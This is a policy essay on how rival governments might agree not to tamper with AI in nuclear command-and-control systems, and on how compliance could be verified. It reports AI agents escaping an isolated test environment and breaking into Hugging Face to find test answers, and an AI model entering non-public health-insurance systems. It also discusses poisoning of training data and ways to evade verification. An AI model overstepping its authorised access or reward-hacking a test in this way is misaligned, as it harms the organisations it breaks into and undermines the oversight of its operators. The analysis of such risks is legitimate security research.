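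"Any action" could include a cyberattack that damaged a reactor. Mehmood wants the two governments to remove any doubt through a separate agreement or an informal understanding. He also suggests that they clarify whether they would tolerate cyber spying that doesn't prepare for an attack. The treaty doesn't currently restrict spying.

Every 1 January, India and Pakistan give each other the latitude and longitude of their sites. There are no inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts between the two governments, but India suspected it would become a way to introduce inspections, and Pakistan gave in.

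Only the lists from 1999 are public, and they give positions in degrees and minutes, without seconds. Mehmood calculates that each entry places a site somewhere within a circle whose radius is between 3 and 6 km, so the area can be as large as about 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the lists give the position of a nearby town. A critic whom Mehmood interviewed fears that the lists could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack, but coordinates this vague would add little to what satellites show. A pilot can still use them to see which area to avoid. An equivalent for software is hard to think of, because a rival's hackers who were told to avoid "networks near Colorado Springs" would not know which networks that meant.

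Mehmood argues that each country may choose which sites to list, so an incomplete list doesn't break the treaty. This reading is generous, because the text refers to each country's "nuclear installations and facilities" without mentioning exceptions. But neither government has publicly accused the other of violating the duty to exchange lists, even after a 1992 press report that Pakistani sources considered India's first list incomplete. Both seem to have accepted some vagueness to keep the exchange going.

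The treaty hasn't removed suspicion. Early on 28 May 1998, hours before Pakistan's first nuclear tests, its foreign ministry summoned the Indian high commissioner and warned of the consequences of an attack on Pakistani nuclear sites. It had received intelligence reports that India and Israel were planning one. India replied that it would uphold the treaty, Israel denied the story, and the American government concluded that an attack was unlikely. Pakistan still feared an attack even though the two countries had exchanged seven lists, which contradicts Mehmood's claim that the treaty has "laid to rest fears" of such attacks. But India's reply does show that a government can point to a written rule when it needs to reassure a rival quickly.

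### The crisis of May 2025

The treaty faced its hardest known test in May 2025. India launched missile and air strikes on 7 May after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the fighting lasted until 10 May. India hit Pakistani air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles", according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quoted in The Tribune's *India 5th largest military spender in world in 2025* (2026). SIPRI added that both countries took steps to avoid escalation. It had been more alarmed a year earlier, when it warned about the combination of such strikes with disinformation, as ThePrint reports in *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025).

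An air base with a nuclear role isn't necessarily a nuclear installation under the treaty. India may therefore have struck close to Pakistan's nuclear forces without violating it, unless a base it hit was storing nuclear material. No public evidence confirms a deliberate attack on a listed site.

India may have accidentally hit Kirana Hills, an area near the city of Sargodha associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. Rumours of a strike there spread during the fighting. On 12 May an Indian air marshal, A.K. Bharti, thanked a journalist for telling him that the hills housed a nuclear installation, and said, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there." In August 2026 the retired head of India's armed forces, General Anil Chauhan, gave a different account. He said India had sent many loitering munitions, drones that circle in search of a target, to find radars around Sargodha. If such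 a drone finds nothing within about two hours, it comes down and explodes. One "must have come and hit one of those hills", he said, according to the Hindustan Times' *India didn't target Pakistan's Kirana Hills; loitering munition hit it inadvertently* (2026).

Chauhan's "must have" suggests he was guessing and didn't know of a particular drone. The International Atomic Energy Agency had ruled out a radiation leak, but The Tribune's *Former CDS’s Kirana Hills remarks raise questions on India’s Operation Sindoor* (2026) points out that this doesn't settle whether anything struck the hills. If Chauhan is right, India probably complied with the treaty's wording, which bans only actions "aimed at" causing damage. It is unclear whether Pakistan had ever listed the site. Bharti said India didn't know about it, which would mean it wasn't on the lists, but he may have been joking.

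According to Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills*, the former American diplomat Elizabeth Threlkeld observed that Pakistan could have mistaken such an accident for a deliberate attack on a nuclear site. The treaty gave India no agreed way to explain the accident. Five months before the crisis, Mehmood had proposed a joint commission to address such questions, including how to prevent accidental attacks. The two countries had recognised the need for something similar in 1999 but never set it up.

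The yearly exchange continued after the crisis. On 1 January 2026, diplomats in New Delhi and Islamabad handed over the lists simultaneously, for the 35th year in a row, according to Infobae's *India y Pakistán intercambiaron listas de instalaciones nucleares y de prisioneros* (2026). That same week, an Indian minister and a Pakistani politician shook hands at a funeral in the first direct meeting between senior figures since the fighting. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the treaty the only bilateral instrument the two countries have "unfailingly implemented".

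The treaty may soon matter for software too. SIPRI found that India and Pakistan combined cyber operations with fighting for the first time in May 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads* (2026). Neither country has publicly adopted Mehmood's proposal for a cyber rule.

### Two promises about cyber operations

In 2015 a group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms at the UN. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. The norm applies to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so states can argue about what the law forbids. No organization checks compliance, so each victim has to identify its attacker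 and persuade others that it is right.

The UN General Assembly called on states to follow the norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Another attack blacked out part of Kyiv a year later. American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over a series of operations that included both attacks. Russia denied responsibility, and in 2021 it joined other UN members in again endorsing the norms it was accused of breaking.

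Another weakness is that the norm's wording probably does not cover preparations for an attack. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement. If the agencies were right, the hackers had mostly set up access for later use without damaging anything. A ban on damaging nuclear AI would have the same gap, because a rival could spend years inside a warning network preparing an attack and break the ban only when it attacked.

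In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets and other business information to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. Ministers were to review it twice a year, with a hotline for problems that arose in between.

Whether this changed China's behaviour is disputed. The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that it was detecting far fewer intrusions by groups based in China, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and by the summer of 2015 it was threatening sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking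 for private profit. By late 2018, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the promise. According to *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* (2021), tensions over cyberspace had only risen since the two presidents' agreement.

The decline is also hard to interpret because FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. Chinese hackers may have stolen less, or they may have become better at hiding. The promise also banned only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, so an investigator who found a Chinese intruder in an American aircraft company still had to show that the stolen designs were meant for a commercial rival and not for the Chinese air force. A rule that allowed spying on NC3 but not preparation for an attack would raise the same difficulty, and investigators would have much less time to resolve it.

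### What the lasting rules have in common

| Rule | Duty | Checks and contact | Record | Would it forbid secretly corrupting a warning model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Report signs of interference with missile-warning systems | Hotline, later joined by risk reduction centres; no check on silence | No publicly known report of interference | No, but the owner would have to report serious signs of it |
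| Dangerous military activities agreement, 1989 | Prevent harmful interference with command networks by nearby forces in peacetime | Complaint procedure and a yearly commission | No well-known use of the complaint procedure | Almost certainly not |
| India–Pakistan treaty, 1988 | Take no action aimed at damaging nuclear sites | Yearly lists; no inspections or commission | 35 exchanges, no confirmed deliberate attack, one possible accident | Only if the aim was to damage a nuclear site |
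| UN norm, 2015 | Do not damage or impair critical infrastructure by cyber means | None | Attacks on Ukraine's power grid; Volt Typhoon probably outside the wording | Doubtful, since it concerns services to the public |
| Obama–Xi promise, 2015 | Do not steal business secrets for commercial advantage | Hotline and talks between ministers | Decline in detected theft that began earlier, then accusations of violations | No |

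The three older agreements are all narrow. In 1994 and 1998, India tried to add cities and economic centres to its treaty with Pakistan. Pakistan refused because it relies on nuclear threats to offset India's larger conventional forces. Mehmood thinks any attempt to renegotiate the treaty now could easily destroy it. But being narrow isn't enough, since the Obama–Xi promise was narrow too.

Reciprocity probably matters more. India and Pakistan could each bomb the other's reactors, and each would suffer from the fallout and the retaliation. The Obama–Xi promise applied to both countries, but the United States gave up little because it already said that it didn't steal secrets for its companies. China gave up something valuable, largely to avoid sanctions. In this respect, a rule on nuclear AI would be closer to the treaty between India and Pakistan, at least for rivals that both rely on such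 systems and could both break into them.

Routine contact seems to help, though the evidence is weaker than one might expect. The most durable rule in the table involves one exchange of papers a year and no regular meetings, while the less durable Obama–Xi promise came with a ministerial dialogue. Perhaps the yearly exchange lasts because it requires so little effort, and officials can carry it out when relations are at their worst without appearing to make a concession.

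A better predictor of success in these cases may be how easily the victim can detect a violation and identify who did it. A state that bombs a reactor would struggle to deny it, whereas Russia and China could deny the cyber operations for years. Interference with nuclear AI would carry shared dangers like those of bombing a reactor, but it would be at least as easy to deny as the attacks on Ukraine's grid. The survival of the two American–Soviet agreements is weak evidence on this point, because neither seems to have been seriously violated.

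### Whether the rules caused the restraint

A long record without attacks may only show that nobody wanted to attack. The India–Pakistan treaty has been in force since January 1991. Suppose that without it, the chance of one country deliberately attacking the other's nuclear sites would have been 2% each year. The chance of 35 years without an attack would then be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, so the clean record would be weak evidence that the treaty prevented attacks. If the yearly chance had been 10%, the figure would fall to about 2.5%, and the record would be much stronger evidence.

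The higher figure is easier to defend for the early 1980s than for later years. But the fear of a strike began to subside after the spoken promise of 1985, three years before the treaty, and Pakistan had threatened to retaliate against Mumbai even earlier. To that extent, the treaty recorded restraint that already existed. Mehmood also discusses nuclear policy analyst Toby Dalton's view that the treaty is largely symbolic. In this view, the two countries now hold back because both have openly built nuclear arsenals, and satellite pictures have made the lists obsolete.

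Mehmood replies that the treaty changed how the two armed forces work. He argues that they lowered the alert levels of the air defences around their nuclear sites, and that commanders now need permission from the political leadership to treat such a site as an ordinary target. He presumes that the armed forces also program their weapons to avoid the listed positions. Military plans are secret, as he acknowledges, so outsiders can't confirm much of this. If he is right about the permission, the treaty had an effect that deterrence alone might not have produced, because an officer who wanted to strike a reactor would have to ask first, which would give the leaders time to refuse.

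## Could anyone tell whether the rule was being kept?

A government whose warning software makes a serious error has to answer four questions before it can fairly accuse a rival of breaking the rule. Did somebody interfere with the software, or did it fail by itself? Who interfered? Did a government order it? Was the intruder spying or preparing an attack? Investigators can often answer some of these, but they usually need days or months. A missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour. According to The Straits Times, the experts who proposed red lines in September 2026 think a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival has attacked.

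A government could also find each step in the worst explanation convincing and still probably be wrong about the whole. Suppose the steps are these: somebody interfered, it was the rival, the rival's leaders ordered it, and they were preparing an attack. If the government is 80% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that the whole explanation is right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

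### Did the system fail by itself?

An owner can check a program or a finished model by computing a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Comparing it with the fingerprint of the approved version takes minutes. But this catches only changes made after approval. If an intruder altered the training data earlier, the owner will have approved a corrupt model, and the fingerprints will still match.

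Investigators then have to search the data, where honest mistakes are common. Suppose the people who labelled a training set of a million radar tracks got 1% of them wrong, or 10,000 tracks, and an intruder mislabelled another 200, all of one type of missile. A single wrong label would not be evidence of tampering, since most are honest mistakes. But if the set has 1,000 tracks of that missile, ordinary mistakes would account for only about 10 of them, so 200 more would stand out. A contractor who misunderstood the readings from one radar could produce the same cluster, however, so the investigators would need older copies of the data and records of who had changed it. They could also train a new model on a clean copy to see whether the error disappeared, but this would show only that the data had caused the error, not why the data was wrong.

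AI can also make alarming mistakes without interference. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts an example reported by CNN. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to produce an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship. Nothing in Biddle's account points to outside interference, but a rival who had secretly altered the model could have caused the same error.

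A commander can sometimes judge that an alarm is false without knowing what caused it. In 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was false, although he didn't know what had gone wrong with the system. Independent sensors can support such a judgement within minutes, but they can't show whether a rival tampered with the software.

### Who did it?

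To identify an intruder, investigators compare its tools, servers and working habits with those from earlier intrusions. Intelligence services may add information from inside the suspected government. Unal and Afina (2020), in *How to Deter Cyberattacks on Nuclear Weapons Systems*, say identification can take weeks or months. They wrote soon after the discovery of an intrusion at the agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Experts were already blaming Russia, but the US government did not formally accuse Russia's foreign intelligence service until April 2021, four months after the discovery.

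Unal and Afina think the greater difficulty is presenting the evidence to other countries, because doing so could reveal the design of a nuclear network, which is highly classified and could help another attacker. A government might therefore be sure that China had corrupted its warning model and still be unable to convince its allies. Confronting China privately would reveal less, since China would already know part of the network.

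Good records helped only partly to identify the intruder in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder in hours, when this would usually take days. The company could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, but it did not know which model powered them.

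The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the victim's account.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices agents using the internet and exchanging messages without permission | |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to damage inside the company, unaware of how significant the agents' messages are | |
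| 11 July | Does not know that its agents are breaking into Hugging Face | The break-in begins |
| 16 July | Has not connected the break-in with its agents | Publishes an account of the break-in, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts an investigation | |
| 20 July | Connects its agents with the break-in | |
| 21 July | Announces publicly that its models were responsible | |

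The break-in was attributed nine days after it began, and only because OpenAI, which owned the intruder, found out partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realized it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Both companies were willing to talk, but two rival militaries might never have shared this information.

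### Did a government order it?

OpenAI staff had told the models to attack test software and had reduced their safeguards, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as dangerous actions "that no human directed", but people had directed part of it. A military agent could also exceed its orders. If officers told it to break into a rival's air defence systems and map them, it might follow a connection into the nuclear warning network, which they had not told it to enter.

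EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports another case, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, during internal training and testing in June. OpenAI said it had no evidence that anyone's individual records were accessed. Biddle notes that the AI company Anthropic has also disclosed unexpected break-ins by its software during tests.

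None of these systems resembled a nuclear command network, and European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) cautions that the OpenAI case does not show that a language model could get into one. The case does show that an intrusion into an outside organisation can happen without a state, or anyone at all, deciding to carry it out. In 1998, teenagers broke into American military networks without orders, but they did so deliberately.

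BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* relays a warning from American and Chinese experts about a defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country might mistake the response for a deliberate attack and retaliate before officials had worked out what happened.

Stray agents should make a government slower to conclude that an intrusion was a deliberate hostile act, but they also give states an excuse. A state that had ordered its agents to corrupt a rival's warning model could blame a failed test, and the events of 2026 would make that explanation plausible.

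Even an honest government may not know whether it is keeping the rule. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that private companies hold the most advanced AI, and that some recent intrusions became known only because companies reported them. If the OpenAI agents had entered a Chinese warning network on 11 July and Beijing had called Washington the next day, American officials could have sincerely but wrongly denied any American involvement.

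### Was it spying or preparation for an attack?

Forensic evidence can show which files an intruder read or changed and what its software could do. By 16 July, Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, though it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The owner of a warning system would want to know the same things after an intrusion. But such evidence covers only past actions, so Acton's worry about what an intruder might do next would remain.

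AI agents can leave better evidence of their purpose than a human spy does. OpenAI's records of its agents' written reasoning and messages showed that they were trying to pass the test. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. Their report and OpenAI's full report appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in began. Written reasoning may not reveal every cause of a model's behaviour, but it is much more evidence than investigators usually have.

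However, the intruder's owner holds these records. OpenAI could open them to outsiders with some embarrassment. A military cyber command that did so would expose its methods and targets, and a government under suspicion could refuse for that reason even if it were innocent.

Even a verdict that takes four months is useful, because the rival can respond by ending its own restraint, which is the penalty in the repeated game. It would come too late only for a crisis already under way.

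### What the two governments could tell each other

Either government could send a notice without opening its secret networks. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 requires notice from the owner of the system that shows signs of interference. In September 2026, American and Chinese negotiators discussed requiring it from the owner of the agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, each country would tell the other if one of its autonomous systems did something that could look like an attack, and might also warn of rogue AI anywhere in the world. Together, the two duties would give both governments a reason to notify each other.

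The owner of an agent can report only what it knows. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. For commercial agents, a duty to report between governments would therefore require companies to monitor their agents and inform their own government promptly. Al-Sayed calls a channel modelled on the nuclear risk reduction centres pointless without regulation of AI companies. This is a fair warning about other agents, but it goes too far for military ones, because a government that runs the agents itself already holds the records.

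The new American–Chinese incident channel could carry such notices, but in mid-November neither government had said publicly what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes reports. Agreed questions would make a call more useful. The risk reduction centres use short messages in fixed formats, and Al-Sayed thinks that adopting similar formats for AI could push governments to consider the technical and organisational issues in advance. For a suspected intrusion, a form might ask the following:

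- Does the software or agent belong to anyone in your country?
- Have you told its operators to stop it?
- Which of our systems did it enter, and what did it change?
- When will you send your next answer?

The form should have separate answers for "it is not ours" and "we have not found anything yet". In the days before OpenAI made the connection, only the second answer would have been accurate.

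Perkovich and colleagues' idea of prompt withdrawal would complement the form because it applies whether or not anyone ordered the intrusion. An intruder that had altered a model would also have to disclose its changes so that the owner could repair the model.

A call may not prove that an intrusion was unintended. If the caller describes details that the victim has not released, it probably knows something about the intrusion, and if the activity stops soon after the call, the caller probably controls it. But both would also be true of a government that had ordered an attack and wanted to hide it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, finds it unclear how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

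A call blaming a stray agent could carry more weight if the other government did not make one after every intrusion. Suppose a victim has suffered 100 intrusions, 50 ordered by that government and 50 carried out by stray agents. If the government calls to blame a stray agent every time, the calls give no information, and the victim should still put the chance that any one intrusion was ordered at 50%.

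Now suppose the caller must list every machine the agent entered, including those the victim has not found. An honest government gives a full list in 40 of its 50 cases. A dishonest one does so in only 5 of its 50, because it would lose its hidden access. A call with a full list would then be honest in 40 cases out of 45, or about 89%. But the victim can't check whether the list is complete. A dishonest government with two ways into the network could reveal one and keep the other, and so look honest while giving up little.

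A call is more convincing if it comes before the victim has noticed anything, because a government would rarely expose its own successful operation. But the agent's owner can make such a call only if it notices before the victim does, and OpenAI did not.

Governments could also keep records of what they told each agent to do and who approved it, for use in a later inquiry. To prove that nobody had rewritten the records, a government could send its rival a fingerprint of each day's file in advance, in the form of a code that would not reveal the contents. If a dispute arose, the government could open the file for the relevant day, and the rival could check that it matched the fingerprint. This would expose a rewritten record but not a missing one. A government could leave its most secret orders out of the file, so the records would be more useful for settling honest disputes than for catching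 a determined cheat.

### What a state can do by itself

If nobody can reliably check compliance, a government still has to protect itself. Unal and Afina recommend mapping the network to find its critical parts, building different kinds of backup, designing systems that keep working under stress, detecting interference reliably, and auditing often. For a warning model, this could mean storing earlier versions offline, testing the current version on cases left out of training, and drilling officers to work without it.

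Separating networks also helps. The European Leadership Network article recommends layers of barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised role. But separation does not protect a network completely. The agents escaped from a test environment that OpenAI (2026) had described as "highly isolated". A nuclear network also occasionally needs new software and data from outside, and each delivery gives an intruder an opportunity.

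The Rome Declaration of July 2026 brought wider attention to reviews of such defences. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes the Vatican meeting that produced it. The more than 200 participants included Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They issued the declaration on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. They were not acting for governments, so the declaration binds no state.

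*Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026) demands fail-safe reviews, which each state would carry out on its own forces, to make nuclear forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". The participants also asked states to prevent cyber operations against NC3. This comes close to a non-interference pledge, but they did not say whether it covered spying. Their proposed treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command concerns states' own weapons.

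The European Leadership Network article says a review should test whether safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use still work once AI is introduced, whether anyone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. States would repeat the review as the technology changed. This is particularly important for machine learning, because a model that passed last year may since have been retrained on new data. A rival does not have to believe the results, since the state conducts the review for its own benefit.

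Longer decision times would help with all four questions. The declaration calls for states to move away from launching on warning, and the European Leadership Network article recommends making forces less ready so that a launch takes longer. A few extra hours might be enough to compare independent sensors, switch to an older model and wait for a rival's second answer, but would not be enough to identify an intruder.

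These measures do not replace a norm, because they don't give the two sides a shared idea of what is off limits or what to do about an intruder. Better detection could make a crisis more frightening, because the owner would find more intruders and have to guess each one's purpose. An agreed procedure for withdrawal would give the owner something to try before assuming the worst.

However, they could make a norm easier to accept. A government that can manage without its warning model loses less if its rival cheats, so relying on a promise it cannot verify is less risky. Its rival also gains less by cheating. In the repeated game, halving that gain would halve the detection rate needed to keep restraint worthwhile in a crisis, from about 32% to 16%. But if both countries protected their systems equally well, retaliation in kind would also hurt less, and the two effects could cancel out. Resilience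 would then do more to reduce each government's fear than to deter cheating.

Unal and Afina likewise want diplomacy alongside resilience. In a Chatham House survey they describe, most of the more than 80 experts saw a need for a code of conduct against attacks on nuclear assets. A government can start building resilience without its rival's consent, but a poorer nuclear power may be unable to afford backup data centres or enough specialists to audit its models. Such a state would have more reason to want a rule but would find it harder to tell whether a richer rival was keeping it.

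## Where should the line around protected systems run?

A government can leave a rival's systems alone only if it knows which ones the rule covers. A narrow rule would protect only AI used solely for nuclear command, such as a model that guards the network carrying launch orders. A broad rule would protect every AI system tied to nuclear weapons, including shared and commercial systems outside NC3.

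The narrow rule is clear and would restrict armed forces little, but it would cover few systems. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, found that the United States, China and Russia all use at least some command systems for both nuclear and conventional operations. The broad rule would cover those systems too, so it would forbid attacks that all three countries expect to make in a conventional war. According to a paper published by the research firm NSI (2021), all three countries' military doctrines call for attacks on command systems in space and on land, which could include early-warning radars.

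Giving up attacks on command systems could require more troops. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) describes how the United States, with few forces nearby, would probably defend the Baltic states by striking command systems deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements. Stationing more troops there would reduce the need for those strikes, but Russia would see the deployment as a provocation.

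A workable rule probably has to combine two kinds of ban. It could ban all entry into a small set of core nuclear systems, but ban only tampering with data and models in the shared systems around them.

### Four hard cases

| System | Under a narrow rule | Under a broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Warning system that also guides conventional missile defence | Unprotected, because it has a conventional use | Protected, though an enemy has a strong military reason to attack it |
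| Commercial data centre that hosts some nuclear planning software | The software is protected, but the building and its power supply are not | Protected as a whole, including customers with no nuclear role |
| General AI model used by many ministries, NC3 staff among them | Unprotected | Protected, perhaps in every office that uses it |
| Contractor that supplies training data | Unprotected | Protected, though an intruder may not know who buys the data |

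**The warning system.** In 2019 Acton thought that only one American early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in England, was likely to play a significant part in defence against conventional ballistic missiles. He expected other radars to do so if conventional missiles gained range. Warning satellites could also take on a role in conventional defence. Early-warning radars can hardly see long-range gliders, which are launched by rocket and then glide to their target, so a country facing conventional gliders would need its satellites to detect them. Under a narrow rule, a radar or satellite would lose its protection once it helped defend against conventional weapons, and an enemy could then feed false data to software that also warns of nuclear attack.

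The broad rule would prevent this, but it would require a government at war to spare a radar that was helping to shoot down its missiles. Few governments would agree to that. They might agree not to corrupt the warning model, since they could still jam or bomb the radar. Jamming or bombing it is dangerous too, because the owner might take the attack for the start of a nuclear strike, but at least the owner would know about it.

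Perkovich and colleagues discuss a satellite rule that draws a similar distinction and might ban false signals but allow jamming. They point out that a rule limited to strategic satellites would spare both countries from defining the edges of NC3 or explaining which systems have two purposes. However, it would not cover the ground centres that merge warning data, where much of the AI is likely to run.

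Planning is one of the five jobs of American NC3, so software used only for nuclear planning would belong in the protected core even if it ran in a rented data centre. The narrow rule would bar a rival from entering the software but allow it to cut off the building's electricity. The broad rule might also protect the power station, because Perkovich and colleagues include power supplies in their definition of NC3. Under that rule, the data centre's other customers, such as banks, shops and the army's supply system, might also gain immunity because they shared the building.

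Cloud companies also move software between buildings as demand changes, so a boundary drawn around the building might move overnight without the rival knowing. It is more practical to protect the planning software and its data against intrusion wherever they are, and leave the building outside the rule. A power cut would interrupt planning, but staff can prepare by keeping a copy elsewhere. A hidden change to the plans is worse, because a president might choose an option that did something other than what the briefing described.

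Suppose the tax office, the foreign ministry and a nuclear headquarters each run their own copy of the same general-purpose AI model. An intruder who alters the tax office's copy changes nothing at the headquarters, so there is no nuclear reason to protect that copy. But an intruder who alters the developer's master copy could reach all three offices with the next update. The rule should cover the master copy and the system that distributes updates if the headquarters uses the model for something that matters. Summarising warning reports might meet that condition, but drafting letters does not.

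Even this limited protection could be hard to accept if it banned spying. Intelligence services want to know how a rival's best models work, and such a ban would put a leading AI company off limits because a few officers used its product. A ban only on altering the master copy would restrict less, though the company would still have to guess whether an intruder meant to spy or to alter the model.

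An intruder into a contractor's systems may not know that the target has a nuclear use, or the target may not have one yet. Suppose a company collects radar images for airports, and in March a foreign intelligence service alters some of them to damage the company's reputation. In September the company sells the same images to the agency responsible for missile warning. The intruder has corrupted a nuclear system by accident, and no list of nuclear systems would have included the company in March. A rule could require the intruder to disclose the change if it learned of the sale, but the sale would probably be secret.

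A rule can still forbid a state from tampering with data it knows is meant for a rival's nuclear warning or command. For accidental cases, the buyer's own checks would probably help more. For example, the buyer could get data from two contractors and investigate where they disagreed.

Limiting the rule to tampering in shared systems makes all four cases easier but leaves some danger. Perkovich and colleagues worry about spies who enter a shared system without realising that it has a nuclear role, and about attackers who want to affect only its conventional role. The rule would still allow the spying and any attack that did not involve tampering. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* proposes a top-level approval requirement that extends to networks that also serve conventional forces, so at least some of these operations would need a national leader's approval.

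### When a nuclear connection becomes a shield

If a nuclear connection protects a system from interference, a state may connect valuable AI to its nuclear forces to protect it. For example, an army's AI for managing supplies might be worth 100 units in a war, with a 30% chance that the enemy will disable it. If a nuclear connection cut that chance to 10%, it would save the army 20 units on average. The army would gain even if the extra equipment and security checks used up several of those units. The added risk of nuclear war would fall largely on other people, including those in the rival country.

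A real connection would raise the danger that the rule was meant to lower, because it would give malware and faulty data another route into the nuclear network. If each connection has a 1% chance per year of letting something harmful through, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 2% with two connections and about 18% with 20.

A state could also falsely claim that a system was connected to nuclear weapons. Suppose disabling a protected system in a war benefits the enemy by 10 units, but harms it by 200 if the system really is nuclear. If the enemy cannot tell which claims are true, it should hold back as long as more than 5% of them are. Because a mistake would be so harmful, an owner with ten nuclear systems could add almost 190 false claims before the enemy stopped holding back. The ten real systems would then lose their protection too.

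This temptation has limits. The strict security on nuclear networks would slow down a supply system that needed frequent updates. Officers responsible for nuclear weapons would probably resist new connections for the same reason they worry about existing ones. A rule that applied only in peacetime would also not protect an army in war, though it could still protect an AI company from foreign spies and saboteurs.

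Abuse of the rule would be hard to prove, because states also share systems between nuclear and conventional forces to save money. Acton reports that the United States cut spare capacity in its nuclear command system for that reason after the Cold War, while relying more on equipment that also serves conventional forces. A government that connected its supply software to a nuclear network could give the same reason, whether or not it was true.

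### Making owners separate their systems

The law of war deals with a similar problem with hospitals. A hospital can lose its protection if an army uses it to harm the enemy, for example by firing from the roof, though the enemy must normally give a warning first. A rule on nuclear AI could likewise protect only systems that their owner keeps apart from its conventional forces. This would reverse the incentive to connect the two, since an owner who wanted protection for an early-warning model would have to disconnect it from the army's supply software.

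A rival might welcome separation within a country's own network. A Chinese participant in the study by Perkovich and colleagues wanted to encourage isolation, safer supply chains and backups because these strengthen a country's own cyber defence, but said that measures meant to weaken the other side's nuclear capability would look like a threat. Separation should count as defensive.

But completely separating nuclear from conventional systems is expensive and may be impossible. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain had aircraft or missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so the networks that control the two kinds of operation may meet at the weapon. Requiring very strict separation might leave almost nothing protected. It could exclude even the shared warning systems, where a false alarm would do the most harm.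 A rival would also have no way to inspect the wiring to confirm that the systems were separate.

Separating the software would be more realistic than using separate radars, since two sets of computers would cost much less than two radars. One radar could send its data to two models on different computers, one for nuclear warning and the other for conventional missile defence. A rule against interference would protect the warning model and leave the missile-defence model as an ordinary wartime target. It would also have to ban feeding false data into the radar, since that data would reach both models.

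States could separate nuclear from conventional command systems as they replace old equipment. Acton suggests that greater awareness of the risks could lead them to buy command systems that are less exposed to attacks aimed at conventional forces. A rule could require separation in new systems immediately and protect existing ones for a fixed period, perhaps ten years, while their owners rebuild them. During that period, some shared systems would remain protected, even though the rule is meant to discourage sharing.

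### Private lists and a digital mark

Naming protected systems in private would avoid publishing a list of targets, though the rival would still receive one. Capping the length of the private list could limit abuse. If an owner with ten nuclear systems could name only 20, it could list all ten and add at most ten false claims.

The two governments would struggle to agree on a limit to how many systems each could list as protected. The American network is very large, while a country with a small arsenal may have far fewer systems to protect. An equal limit that suited the smaller country would leave most of the American network uncovered, and a higher limit for the United States would look like a privilege. The list would also have to reach the people who plan cyber operations so that they could avoid the systems on it, and each person who saw it could leak it.

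Alternatively, an owner could name a system only after finding an intruder in it, which would require no list. A dishonest owner could abuse this too, by claiming a nuclear role for any computer it wanted a rival to leave. But the rival could count these claims, and would have good reason to doubt them if the owner made one after every intrusion it found.

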